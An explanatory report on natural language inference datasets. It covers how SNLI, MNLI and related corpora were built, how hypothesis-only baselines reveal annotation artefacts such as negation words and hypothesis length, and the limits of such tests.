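# Stylistic artefacts in natural language inference datasets and their effect on generalisation

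## What is natural language inference, and how are its datasets made?

Natural language inference (NLI), also called recognising textual entailment, is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers in natural language processing have long treated it as a test of understanding. Each example consists of two sentences and a label. A reader takes one sentence, the *premise*, to be true and judges the other, the *hypothesis*, on that basis. Most datasets allow three labels for this judgement: *entailment* if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, *contradiction* if it must be false, and *neutral* if it may be either.

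The same premise about two dogs can be paired with hypotheses for all three labels. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) give this example from their instructions to the people who wrote the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which was about a hundred times larger than its predecessors.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
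|---|---|---|
| Two dogs are running through a field. | There are animals outdoors. | entailment |
| Two dogs are running through a field. | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral |
| Two dogs are running through a field. | The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction |

A model for this task takes in both sentences and outputs a label, and the simplicity of that output is much of the task's appeal. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) points out that the task poses no hard machine-learning problem except working out what the sentences mean. A high score is therefore good evidence of comprehension, but only if the model has to compare the two sentences. In many datasets, the hypothesis alone can reveal the label.

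"Follows" has a looser meaning in NLI than in logic. "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall" by its form, whatever "tall" and "thin" mean. But "There are animals outdoors" follows from the sentence about the dogs only if the reader knows that dogs are animals and that fields are normally outside. NLI datasets rely on ordinary readers to make these judgements and treat the majority's answer as correct. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls this "entailment by democracy".

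Annotators also need a rule about whether the two sentences describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of a premise that reports a boat sinking in the Pacific and a hypothesis that reports a boat sinking in the Atlantic. If both sentences are about the same boat, they contradict each other; if there may be two boats, the pair is neutral. Either rule causes problems when applied to every pair. An annotator who never assumes a shared event will find contradictions only between universal claims, while one who always assumes it must say that "I had a sandwich for lunch today" contradicts a sentence reporting Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court.

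### Hypotheses written to order

Bowman and colleagues used photographs to mostly avoid uncertainty about whether two sentences describe the same event. Their premises are captions from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 images, and every hypothesis had to be an alternative caption for the same photo. Workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk saw a caption, but not the photo, and wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. They could draw on the caption and their knowledge of the world. The form had a separate box for each label, so workers wrote each sentence to fit a label they had already been given.

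About 2,500 people took part. Their sentences averaged 8.3 words, compared with 14.1 for the captions. The guidance they received included a warning against reusing the same sentence for many captions, which a few had done. The 570,152 resulting pairs were split almost evenly among the three labels because the form required one sentence for each label.

To check the labels, the team sent about a tenth of the pairs to four more workers each, who picked a label. Any label with at least three of the five votes, including the writer's, became the *gold label*, which evaluations treat as the correct answer. All five votes agreed on 58 per cent of the pairs. About 2 per cent had no three-vote majority, and evaluations leave those out. Agreement was lowest on neutral pairs, and later work also found disagreement on them. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, asked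 five people to relabel each of 225 SNLI pairs originally labelled neutral. All five agreed on 105 pairs, and for 31 pairs the majority chose entailment. The researchers deliberately included many pairs whose label changes when readers see the photo, so these counts don't estimate the rates for SNLI as a whole. But they show that a gold label partly reflects how one group of readers settled the doubtful cases.

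Captions describe visible scenes in plain words and rarely concern time, belief or possibility. Williams and colleagues built the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI or MNLI) to widen the range while keeping the procedure nearly the same. Its 433,000 pairs take their premises from ten sources: fiction, government documents, *Slate* magazine, telephone calls, travel guides, the 9/11 Commission's report, face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, non-fiction from Oxford University Press, and the language magazine *Verbatim*. A worker read a line from one of these sources and wrote three sentences about the situation: one that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The team wrote five versions of the instructions to suit the different genres.

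With no photo to tie the sentences together, the boat problem might have come back. Williams and colleagues were surprised that it did not return on any large scale. After some trial and error with the prompts, their checkers agreed about as often as SNLI's had. Some pairs are still odd. One premise reads "I am a lacto-vegetarian", and in its hypothesis the speaker enjoys cheese too much to give up dairy. The gold label is neutral, but one of the four checkers understandably chose entailment, since lacto-vegetarians eat dairy.

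### Ready-made pairs and converted tasks

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak et al., 2018) classifies SNLI and MNLI as *elicited* datasets, meaning that a person is given a premise and a label and writes a hypothesis to match.

In a *judged* dataset, crowd workers only label how two sentences relate, and both sentences come from software or existing text. For SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge), researchers used rules to expand or simplify image and video descriptions, then asked workers to label the resulting pairs. For SciTail, they turned school science questions and their answers into statements and used software to match each statement with sentences from science texts. In Add-one RTE, a program inserts or removes one adjective before a noun, and workers decide whether the new sentence follows from the old one. JOCI is a dataset about common-sense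 likelihood, for which workers rated machine-generated hypotheses on a five-point scale from impossible to very likely. Poliak and colleagues converted that scale to the usual labels by counting only the top point as entailment and only the bottom one as contradiction.

A *recast* dataset needs almost no new human work, because a program converts examples from another language task that already have answers. Definite Pronoun Resolution (DPR) was originally a task of working out what a pronoun refers to. In "People raise dogs because they are obedient", the program replaces "they" with "dogs" to make an entailed hypothesis and with "people" to make one that is not entailed. FrameNet+ (FN+) replaces a word with a supposed paraphrase, so that "the way the system works" becomes "the way the framework works" (entailed) or "the road the system works" (not entailed). Poliak and colleagues doubt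 that such negatives are in the spirit of the task, since some are hardly grammatical. For Semantic Proto-Roles (SPR), the program uses sentence templates to turn annotations, such as whether a participant was aware of an event, into hypotheses.

This report separates these methods because they assign the label at different stages. The writer of an elicited hypothesis knows the label while choosing the words, but the sentences in a judged dataset are written before anyone labels them.

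Language models now do some of this work. In *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) used one model to write premises in 38 domains, from recipes to legal documents. They used a second model, which they had tuned on MNLI, to write a hypothesis for each premise and then a label, producing 684,929 pairs. The method resembles elicitation with a model in place of the crowd worker, except that the label comes after the hypothesis.

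### Test scores and unfamiliar data

A dataset usually has three parts. A model learns from the *training set*, its developers compare versions of it on the *development set*, and its final score comes from the *test set*, which contains examples it was not trained on. That score is normally accuracy, the share of test examples on which the model's label matches the gold label. SNLI has 550,152 training pairs and 10,000 each for development and testing; MNLI has 392,702 training pairs and 20,000 each for development and testing. In both, no premise occurs in more than one part. This prevents a model from scoring better by memorising premises, but it does not remove phrasing that the same crowd used throughout the dataset.

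Accuracy means little without a floor to compare it with. The usual floor is the *majority rate*, the accuracy of always giving a dataset's most common label:

$$\text{majority rate} = \frac{\text{number of test examples with the most common label}}{\text{number of test examples}}$$

A program that always guesses a dataset's most common label will get some answers right without reading either sentence. Its accuracy depends on how many labels there are and how evenly they occur, and it varies a great deal among the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues compared.

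| Dataset | How its makers built it | Pairs (approx.) | Labels | Majority rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | elicited | 570,000 | 3 | 34% |
| MNLI | elicited | 433,000 | 3 | 35% |
| SICK | judged | 10,000 | 3 | 57% |
| MPE (four captions as premise) | judged | 10,000 | 3 | 42% |
| JOCI | judged | 30,000 | 3 | 57% |
| SciTail | judged | 25,000 | 2 | 60% |
| Add-one RTE | judged | 5,000 | 2 | 85% |
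| DPR | recast | 3,400 | 2 | 50% |
| SPR | recast | 150,000 | 2 | 65% |
| FN+ | recast | 150,000 | 2 | 57% |

The MNLI rate is for its development set. An accuracy of 80 per cent is far above the majority rate on SNLI but below it on Add-one RTE. The majority rate also depends on how the labels are grouped. When Bowman and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction into a single "not entailed" label for some of their tests, the rate on SNLI rose to 66 per cent.

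A test is *in-distribution* when its data come from the same source as the training data, and *out-of-distribution* when they come from a different source. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), for example, trained models on MNLI, then tested them in-distribution on MNLI's development data and out-of-distribution on HANS. The examples in HANS were designed so that a model must use sentence structure to get them right.

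Only five of MNLI's ten genres appear in its training set. The *matched* test covers those five, and the *mismatched* test covers the other five, which include fundraising letters. The crowd, the method and the meaning of the labels are the same for all ten genres, so a model can still use any habit that workers carried from one genre to another.

"Out-of-distribution" therefore means only that the test data differ in some way from the training data. Adila and Kang (2021), in *Understanding Out-of-distribution*, use the term for data with a different genre and sentence structure from the training data. One of their test sets is WNLI, in which the hypothesis repeats the premise with an ambiguous pronoun replaced by a possible referent. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, trained on SNLI and tested on a dozen other datasets, including all the others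 in the table above. Several of these have only two labels, so the team had to map the model's three answers to each dataset's labels, and the choice of mapping can affect the score.

In practice, NLI models are usually applied to unfamiliar data. For example, in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) check whether a source supports a generated summary or answer by splitting the generated text into single claims. They use a model trained on MNLI and four other NLI datasets, with each claim as a hypothesis and passages of the source as premises. They prefer this to using a large language model as a judge because the entailment model fits in under a gigabyte of memory and needs one pass per pair, whereas the large model must read the whole document and write out its reasoning.

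### What "style" can mean

Hosseini and colleagues write that "stylistic variations in NLI datasets" affect generalisation, citing Belinkov and colleagues together with Adila and Kang. But the two cited teams studied different things, and a finding about one does not apply to the other.

An *artefact* is any regularity in a dataset that predicts the label but has no bearing on whether the premise supports the hypothesis. Belinkov and colleagues studied words and phrasings in the hypothesis that predict the label without the premise. A common example is a negation word such as "nobody", which in some datasets appears mostly in contradictions. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) calls such patterns "annotation artifacts", while Belinkov and colleagues use "artifacts" and "biases" interchangeably.

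Adila and Kang looked at word overlap, which is a relation between the two sentences. They measure it as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|\text{premise words} \cap \text{hypothesis words}|}{|\text{hypothesis words}|}$$

A model that follows the *lexical overlap heuristic* assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made of its own words. The heuristic correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". It makes the same prediction for the premise "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words but does not entail the hypothesis. A hypothesis can also be entailed when overlap is low. Of the three hypotheses about the dogs, the entailed one has the lowest overlap with its premise, sharing one word in four ("are"), compared with two in seven for the couch and three in eight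 for the stick. Overlap can't be measured from the hypothesis alone, so *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) lists it separately from hypothesis-only prediction.

"Style" can also refer to differences between whole datasets, in genre or labelling convention, which need not involve a shortcut. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, chose their datasets with these differences in mind. SNLI and MNLI share a collection method but differ in genre, while SNLI and SICK have roughly the same genre but differ in method. From a small sample of errors, they concluded that SICK has a narrower definition of contradiction, closer to the one used in logic. In one SICK pair, the first sentence describes a young child running over fallen leaves, and the second describes a young child lying on a leaf-strewn gravel road. SICK labels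 the pair neutral, presumably because there could be two children. Under SNLI's convention that both sentences describe one photo, contradiction would be the natural answer. A model that applied SNLI's convention correctly would therefore be marked wrong on this pair, even if it used no shortcut.

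## How can a model score well without reading the premise?

The simplest way to look for a shortcut in an NLI dataset is to delete the premise from every training and test example, keep the labels, and train a new model on the hypotheses alone. If the label depends on how the two sentences relate, this *hypothesis-only model* should do no better than always guessing the most common label, because the same hypothesis can take any of the labels, depending on its premise. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, gives the example "Two children are swimming in the pool", which follows from "Two boys are swimming in the pool", contradicts "Two women are swimming in the pool", and is neutral if the premise is "Two girls are playing basketball".

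To measure how well a dataset's hypotheses predict its labels without the premises, researchers have to train a new model on the hypotheses alone. If they instead blank out the premises for a model trained on full pairs, the score describes only that model.

### The scores of 2018

Three groups independently published this test on SNLI in 2018. In the slides for their conference talk, *Hypothesis Only Models in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) also credit a 2016 Stanford course project by Sitzmann, Marek and Keselman.

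Tsuchiya used about the plainest classifier there is, Naive Bayes, which treats a sentence as a bag of words and ignores their order:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \; P(y)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid y)$$

Here $y$ is a label and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the words of the hypothesis. For each label, the program multiplies the label's share of the training set by the frequency of each word in hypotheses with that label, then outputs the label with the largest product. On SNLI its accuracy was 63.3 per cent, against a majority rate of 34.3. It was right on 68 per cent of the entailed pairs and 61 per cent each of the neutral and contradictory pairs, so no single label accounts for the score. On SICK the same program only matched the majority rate of 56.7 per cent, labelling 4,919 of the 4,927 test pairs "neutral".

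Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf program that classifies a text by its words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0 per cent on SNLI, 53.9 on matched MNLI and 52.3 on mismatched MNLI, while always choosing the most common label would score 34.3, 35.4 and 35.2. Two other classifiers gave similar results. The mismatched genres do not occur in the training set, so the small drop from matched to mismatched data suggests that most of what fastText learned had little to do with the subject matter of a particular genre.

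Poliak and colleagues tested a neural classifier on ten datasets. They built it by removing the part of InferSent, a network for sentence pairs, that handles the premise. The remaining network turns each hypothesis word into a vector, processes the sentence in both directions, keeps the largest value in each dimension and passes the result to a small classifier.

| Dataset | How its makers built it | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Majority rate | Gain in points |
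|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | elicited | 69.0% | 34.3% | 35 |
| MNLI, matched | elicited | 55.5% | 35.4% | 20 |
| MNLI, mismatched | elicited | 55.2% | 35.2% | 20 |
| SPR | recast | 86.6% | 65.4% | 21 |
| SciTail | judged | 66.6% | 60.0% | 7 |
| JOCI | judged | 62.6% | 57.3% | 5 |
| FN+ | recast | 61.1% | 57.5% | 4 |
| DPR | recast | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Add-one RTE | judged | 85.3% | 85.3% | 0 |
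| SICK | judged | 56.9% | 56.9% | 0 |
| MPE | judged | 42.4% | 42.4% | 0 |

The MNLI figures are for the development data because the test labels are not public. The hypothesis-only model beat the majority rate on six of the ten datasets. On SPR it also beat the best published result for models that read both sentences, 80.6 per cent.

The elicited datasets show the largest gains relative to the majority rate, but the table is weak evidence that elicitation is the cause. Poliak and colleagues reported no general trend by method of construction, and SPR gains as much as MNLI even though its hypotheses were not elicited. The four datasets with no gain are also the smallest, at about 10,000 pairs or fewer each, so a classifier had few examples to learn from. Dataset size also complicates Tsuchiya's comparison of SNLI and SICK. He suspected that SNLI has a bias and SICK does not because people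 composed SNLI's hypotheses, while hand-written rules produced SICK's sentences. The two corpora share a source of captions and have hypotheses of similar length, but SNLI has more than a hundred times as many training pairs.

Stronger classifiers have raised the SNLI score only a little. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019), which is mainly about what the test misses, reports 70.1 per cent with BERT, a network already trained on large amounts of general text. *PECO* (Saxon, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports 71.6 per cent with RoBERTa-large, a bigger network of the same family, and about 60 per cent on MNLI. So Tsuchiya's word counting had already captured most of what these much larger models could detect in SNLI.

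InferSent scores 84.5 per cent on SNLI and 70.2 on MNLI when given both sentences, according to the slides by Poliak and colleagues. On SNLI that is 50 points above the majority rate, and a model can get 35 of those 50 without the premise. On MNLI it can get 20 of 35. These scores don't show whether a full-input model gets its points in the same way. To investigate this, Tsuchiya and Gururangan's team each split the test pairs into those their hypothesis-only classifiers got right and those they got wrong.

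Poliak's team concluded that anyone who reports an NLI score should also report the score of a hypothesis-only version of the same model, as a more demanding baseline than the majority rate. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) reports that a hypothesis-only ELECTRA-Small model scored 61.6 per cent on SNLI, and argues that any accuracy between 33.3 and 61.6 per cent likely comes from spurious correlations. However, a model could reach 55 per cent by comparing the two sentences clumsily, without using any artefacts, so a score in that range is unimpressive but doesn't show that the model relies on spurious correlations.

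### Measuring how much a word gives away

To find out what the classifier uses, Poliak and colleagues counted words. For a word $w$ and a label $l$, they computed the share of hypotheses containing the word that have that label:

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

"Nobody" occurs 52 times in their SNLI list, and the hypothesis is a contradiction every time, so $p(\text{contradiction} \mid \text{Nobody}) = 52/52 = 1$. "Sleeping" occurs 108 times and scores 0.88 for contradiction. A word unrelated to the label would score about one third, because SNLI's three labels are almost equally common.

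Rare words distort this measure because a word that occurs only once scores 1 for the label of the hypothesis it appears in. Poliak's team therefore dropped words with fewer than five occurrences and sorted the rest by frequency, reasoning that common words affect the overall score more.

Gururangan and colleagues used a related quantity, *pointwise mutual information* (PMI). It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

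$$\text{PMI}(w, l) = \log \frac{p(w, l)}{p(w)\,p(l)} = \log \frac{p(l \mid w)}{p(l)}$$

The second form follows from the first because $p(w,l) = p(w)\,p(l \mid w)$. For "Nobody" and contradiction, $p(l \mid w)$ is 1 and $p(l)$ is about one third, so the PMI is about $\log 3$, or 1.10 with natural logarithms. No word can score higher for a label that covers a third of the data. A word unrelated to the label scores 0. For "Nobody" and entailment, the count is zero, so the formula gives minus infinity.

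Gururangan's team dealt with both problems by adding 100 to each word's raw count under each of the three labels, a technique called smoothing. A word then needs many real occurrences to stand out. The table shows the effect on three words that occur only in contradictions. The last row uses the 1,784 occurrences of "nobody is" that Román Jaimes counted in SNLI's training set.

| Occurrences, all in contradictions | Raw $p(l \mid w)$ | Smoothed $p(l \mid w)$ | Smoothed PMI |
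|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 105/305 = 0.34 | 0.03 |
| 52 | 1.00 | 152/352 = 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1,784 | 1.00 | 1,884/2,084 = 0.90 | 1.00 |

Another approach multiplies the PMI by how often the word and the label occur together, a measure called local mutual information. It has the opposite fault. For contradictions in SNLI, the top pair of adjacent words on this measure is "in the", which occurs 33,127 times, though only 42 per cent of those hypotheses are contradictions. Román Jaimes multiplies by the logarithm of the joint count instead:

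$$\text{LF-LMI}(w, l) = \log(\text{count}(w, l)) \cdot \log \frac{p(l \mid w)}{p(l)}$$

This gives roughly $7.5 \times 1.1$, a little over 8, for "nobody is" and about 2.2 for "in the". The new ranking starts with "nobody is", "is sleeping", "at home", "are sleeping" and "watching tv", and at least 83 per cent of the hypotheses containing any of its top fifteen pairs are contradictions.

The phrase "nobody is" occurs in only about 1 per cent of SNLI's 183,187 training contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues point out that even their most telling words are not very frequent, and none of the five words with the highest PMI for contradiction in SNLI occurs in more than 3.2 per cent of contradictions. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, trained Naive Bayes on only the ten most informative words. It barely beat the majority rate on SNLI, but scored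 over 60 per cent on hypotheses written by language models. An accuracy of 67 per cent on SNLI must therefore come from many clues, most of them individually minor.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, listed those clues by collecting patterns of up to three words, with gaps allowed, that occur in at least 50 training hypotheses and predict one label more than half the time. One such pattern is "A" followed by any two words and then "outdoors" at the end of the sentence; 95.9 per cent of the SNLI hypotheses that fit it are entailed. They then trained a classifier on the patterns alone.

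| What the classifier uses | SNLI | MNLI, matched | MNLI, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (majority rate) | 34.3% | 35.4% | 35.2% |
| Single words from the list | 60.2% | 49.8% | 49.6% |
| Patterns of up to three words | 64.4% | 52.9% | 52.9% |
| The whole hypothesis (fastText) | 67.2% | 53.7% | 52.5% |

The patterns capture almost all the signal that fastText extracts from the whole sentence, and they do slightly better on mismatched MNLI. The signal is therefore not very subtle, and could be written out as a long list of phrases.

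The word "Nobody" in an SNLI hypothesis is a very strong clue that the label is contradiction. Liu and colleagues found that 99.7 per cent of the training hypotheses containing it are contradictions, while Proebsting and Poliak report 93 per cent for the third of the training premises they used. It's hard to see how both figures can be right, since the smaller set should lie within the larger one.

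### The habits behind each label

Gururangan and colleagues illustrate the main patterns with one SNLI caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock.

| Label | Hypothesis | Clue |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | vaguer than the caption: no genders, an approximate number |
| neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | an added purpose |
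| contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | a negation |

Entailed hypotheses tend to be vaguer than their premises. A dog becomes an animal, a guitar becomes an instrument, and a beach becomes "outdoors". Exact numbers become "some" or "at least", and men and women become people. This is a safe way to write a true sentence, because a less specific claim needs less support. In one SNLI pair from the team's conference poster, the premise describes men and boys playing frisbee on grass, and the hypothesis is "People play frisbee outdoors."

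To write a neutral hypothesis, a worker has to add something plausible that the caption leaves open, and adding an adjective is an easy way to do this. In SNLI, "tall", "sad", "first" and "favorite" are all associated with the neutral label. Liu and colleagues found that 99.7 per cent of hypotheses containing "tall human" are neutral. Workers also added reasons and purposes, so "because" is associated with neutral too. Román Jaimes's lists show the same association for phrases about intentions, such as "waiting for" and "practicing for".

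Contradictions often contain negations such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". Other clues are "sleeping", which conflicts with nearly any activity, and "naked", which conflicts with any description of clothing. "Cat" is also a clue, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. The poster pairs a premise about three dogs racing with the hypothesis "Three cats race on a track."

Most of these patterns reappear in MNLI in a weaker form, which fits its lower hypothesis-only scores. In Liu and colleagues' lists of the most predictive longer patterns for each corpus, the top one for entailment reaches 96.4 per cent in SNLI but only 71.7 per cent in MNLI. Negation weakens much less, and 89.9 per cent of MNLI hypotheses containing "are never" are contradictions.

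Hypothesis length also helps predict the label. Half of SNLI's neutral hypotheses have nine words or more, while 60 per cent of the entailed ones have seven or fewer, counting punctuation marks as words. About half of all hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral, and a similar share of those with five or fewer are entailed. Guessing from length alone would therefore be right about half the time for these hypotheses, compared with a third of the time for a blind guess. Gururangan and colleagues found a smaller effect in MNLI and suggest that its mixture of genres may be the reason.

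They suspect that the short entailments come from workers who simply deleted words from the caption. To check, they ignored word order and counted the hypotheses whose words all occur in the premise. In SNLI this holds for 8.8 per cent of entailed hypotheses and 0.2 per cent of the others. Because the labels are equally common, about 96 per cent of the hypotheses that are wholly contained in their premise must be entailed:

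$$\frac{8.8}{8.8 + 0.2 + 0.2} \approx 0.96$$

A hypothesis-only model has no premise to compare with, so it cannot detect that a hypothesis is contained in its premise. It benefits only from the shortness of hypotheses that annotators write by cutting words from the premise. In a model that sees both sentences, containment strongly encourages the lexical overlap heuristic, which predicts entailment when the hypothesis's words appear in the premise.

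### Why so many workers wrote the same things

Gururangan's team thinks that workers used rules of thumb to write hypotheses quickly, and that the instructions suggested some of them. Every SNLI worker saw the same example, about two dogs running through a field, and its hypotheses share features with the artefacts found in the dataset. The entailed sentence, "There are animals outdoors", drops the number two and contains two of the five words with the highest PMI for entailment. The neutral sentence adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". The contradiction puts the pets on a couch, and Proebsting and Poliak list "couch" as a give-away word for contradiction, since 81 per cent of the 477 hypotheses containing it have that label.

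This evidence is good but circumstantial. Nobody collected a second SNLI with a different example, and captions of outdoor photographs would lead some workers to write "outdoors" anyway. Proebsting and Poliak found some support when they gave the SNLI instructions to three language models. "There", the first word of the entailed example, became a give-away for entailment in the output of two of the models, though not in the human data.

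Priming is not needed to explain SNLI workers' favourite contradiction. Slides by Poliak and colleagues show the hypothesis "A woman is sleeping" with several premises from the corpus, in which one woman sings while playing the piano, another laughs at her baby shower, and a third plays Jenga. Flickr captions mostly describe people doing things, so a sentence about sleep contradicts a large share of them. A worker who had to write a false caption could keep reusing the idea, and there was no reward on the SNLI form for anything more inventive.

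The slides also cite McRae and colleagues (2005), who asked people to list the features of common things. People say that a dog barks and has a tail, but not that it is larger than a tulip, though they would agree if asked. This matters for NLI because people who write sentences on request draw on a narrow range of what they know to be true. This kind of repetition would probably occur even if every worker took great care.

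Individual labels can still be correct despite these patterns. A dog is an animal, and a woman playing Jenga is not asleep. According to Gururangan and colleagues, the problem is the distribution of examples, which is skewed toward certain kinds of entailment, contradiction and neutral sentence. Course notes from Stanford use negation as an example. Denying something is the best way to contradict it, so the link between "not" and contradiction has a sound basis in language. The notes still class the link as an artefact because a dataset's makers could just as well write negated sentences that are entailed or neutral, and human readers would have no trouble with them.

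### Bad grammar and general knowledge

A hypothesis-only model can score above the majority rate for reasons other than writers' habits. Two of the recast datasets, FN+ and SPR, are examples, though only one of the causes is a flaw.

In FN+, the flaw is that word replacement produces ungrammatical negatives. In one example from slides by Poliak and colleagues, "under their control" in the premise becomes "under their regulate" in the hypothesis. FN+ has few frequent words that give away the label, yet the hypothesis-only model beat the majority rate, and almost all of the improvement came from pairs that are not entailed. Poliak's team sampled 200 hypotheses, 50 for each combination of gold label and model answer, and checked by hand how many were grammatical.

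| | Model answered "entailed" | Model answered "not entailed" |
|---|---|---|
| Gold label "entailed" | 88% grammatical | 68% grammatical |
| Gold label "not entailed" | 38% grammatical | 20% grammatical |

Grammatical sentences are much more common among the entailed pairs, so grammar predicts the label. They are also more common where the model answered "entailed", whichever label was correct. The percentages are rough, with 50 sentences in each cell, but the pattern is what one would expect if the model relied partly on grammar. This is an artefact because a sentence's grammar has no bearing on whether the premise supports it. The conversion program introduces the artefact, so advice to crowd workers would not remove it.

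In SPR, by contrast, the subject of the hypothesis can give away the label. For the premise "He blames imports", one template hypothesis is "Imports were sentient", which is not entailed, and another is that the imports existed after the blaming, which is entailed. The hypothesis-only model correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and "Mr. Falls was sentient", and correctly rejected "The campaign was sentient". It failed on subjects such as "Some" or "Each side", which don't reveal what kind of thing is involved.

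The results for each property fit this explanation. On the 956 development hypotheses about whether a participant was aware of the event, the model scored 88.7 per cent, while always guessing the most common label would score 59.9. For sentience, the figures were 94.4 and 76.3. For whether the participant moved, which depends more on the event itself, they were 93.5 and 93.2. Experts are sentient whatever the sentence says, so a model that learns this has learned a fact about the world. Poliak and colleagues accept that this is "not strictly wrong" as language understanding but consider such examples less interesting as NLI.

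They appeal to an older definition by Glickman and Dagan, on which a premise entails a hypothesis only if it raises the probability that the hypothesis is true:

$$P(\text{hypothesis} \mid \text{premise}) > P(\text{hypothesis})$$

If a premise must make a hypothesis more likely in order to entail it, no ordinary premise entails "Paris is the capital of France", because that sentence is already certain. Most NLI datasets do not apply this rule, so a reader can label such hypotheses correctly from general knowledge. A high hypothesis-only score can therefore mean that workers left clues, that a program wrote bad English, or that many hypotheses are plainly true or false on their own. Telling these causes apart requires looking at the examples.

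### What a low score leaves open

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the classifier may simply have been too weak. Two classifiers in 2018 detected no artefacts in SICK, but when Saxon and colleagues repeated the test with RoBERTa-large, it scored 60.0 per cent, 4 points above the majority rate. Gururangan and colleagues also cite a 2014 paper by Lai and Hockenmaier in which simple features, including the presence of negation, predicted SICK's labels well.

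Each hypothesis in DPR repeats the whole premise with the pronoun filled in, so a person can often judge "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient" from the hypothesis alone. Poliak and colleagues remarked that this design should favour a hypothesis-only model as much as possible. But their classifier, trained on a few thousand examples, couldn't use the information in the hypotheses and scored 50 per cent, exactly the majority rate.

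Recent work still draws strong conclusions from low scores. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which presents an NLI dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two language models with 27 billion parameters each scored between 21 and 29 per cent when they saw only the hypothesis. Because these scores are below the random baseline of 33.3 per cent, the paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artefacts and that a model must reason over the premise and hypothesis together. This conclusion is doubtful for two reasons. First, the figures are F1 scores, which combine how many examples of a label a model finds with how often it is right when it gives that label. If the score is an average over three equally common labels, a model that always gives the same answer gets about 17 per cent, so a score in the twenties may only mean that the models mostly repeated one label. Second, a model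 has no opportunity to learn which words go with which label in this dataset unless it has trained on the dataset's own hypotheses.

A test that hides the premise can also miss clues in the premise. In the NLI version of FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, annotators wrote the premise, so Saxon and colleagues identified it as the sentence that might contain clues. A model that saw only the premise scored 63.5 per cent, whereas always choosing the most common label would score 33.3 per cent. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly look at the claim or the hypothesis, and examines artefacts in how fact-checking datasets construct examples with too little evidence.

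Testing each sentence separately would still not be enough. Feng and colleagues proved this by building datasets with an obvious flaw that such tests miss. In the first, they made three copies of every SNLI example, one with each label, and replaced the premise with the name of the label: "Entailment", "Neutral" or "Contradiction". A hypothesis-only model cannot beat chance, since every hypothesis occurs equally often with each label. A full-input model just reads off the answer. A premise-only model would detect this trick, so in the second dataset they divided the label between the two sentences. They added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis:

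| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each row and each column contains every label once. Knowing that the premise contains A leaves all three labels equally likely, and so does knowing that the hypothesis contains B. Together, A and B determine that the label is entailment. In the strictest form of the dataset, where the input consists only of the code words, a model given only one sentence can do no better than chance, while a model given both can score 100 per cent without understanding English.

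No real dataset contains code words, so the team looked for a natural equivalent in SNLI by giving a hypothesis-only BERT the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1 to 74.6 per cent, compared with 88.3 for BERT with the full premise. With the noun, the model solved about 15 per cent of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had got wrong. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the hypothesis-only model answered "entailment", but the model given the noun "camera" correctly answered "contradiction". The closest training examples in the model's internal representation were about children with cameras, some of them smiling, paired with hypotheses about crying. A person who knew only that the last noun of the premise was "camera" would have no reason to call the pair a contradiction.

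Some of the 4.5-point gain may come from weak but legitimate evidence, so Feng and colleagues seem to go too far in treating all of it as an artefact because the extra word appears useless to a human reader. In their other example, the noun is "train", from a caption about a boy with his toy train, and the hypothesis is "A boy is playing with toys." Boys play with trains, so the word gives the hypothesis a little real support. The "camera" example is still enough to support their main point, that SNLI contains regularities linking a word in the premise to a word in the hypothesis, which a model that sees only hypotheses cannot find.

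## Do models that see both sentences still rely on the clues?

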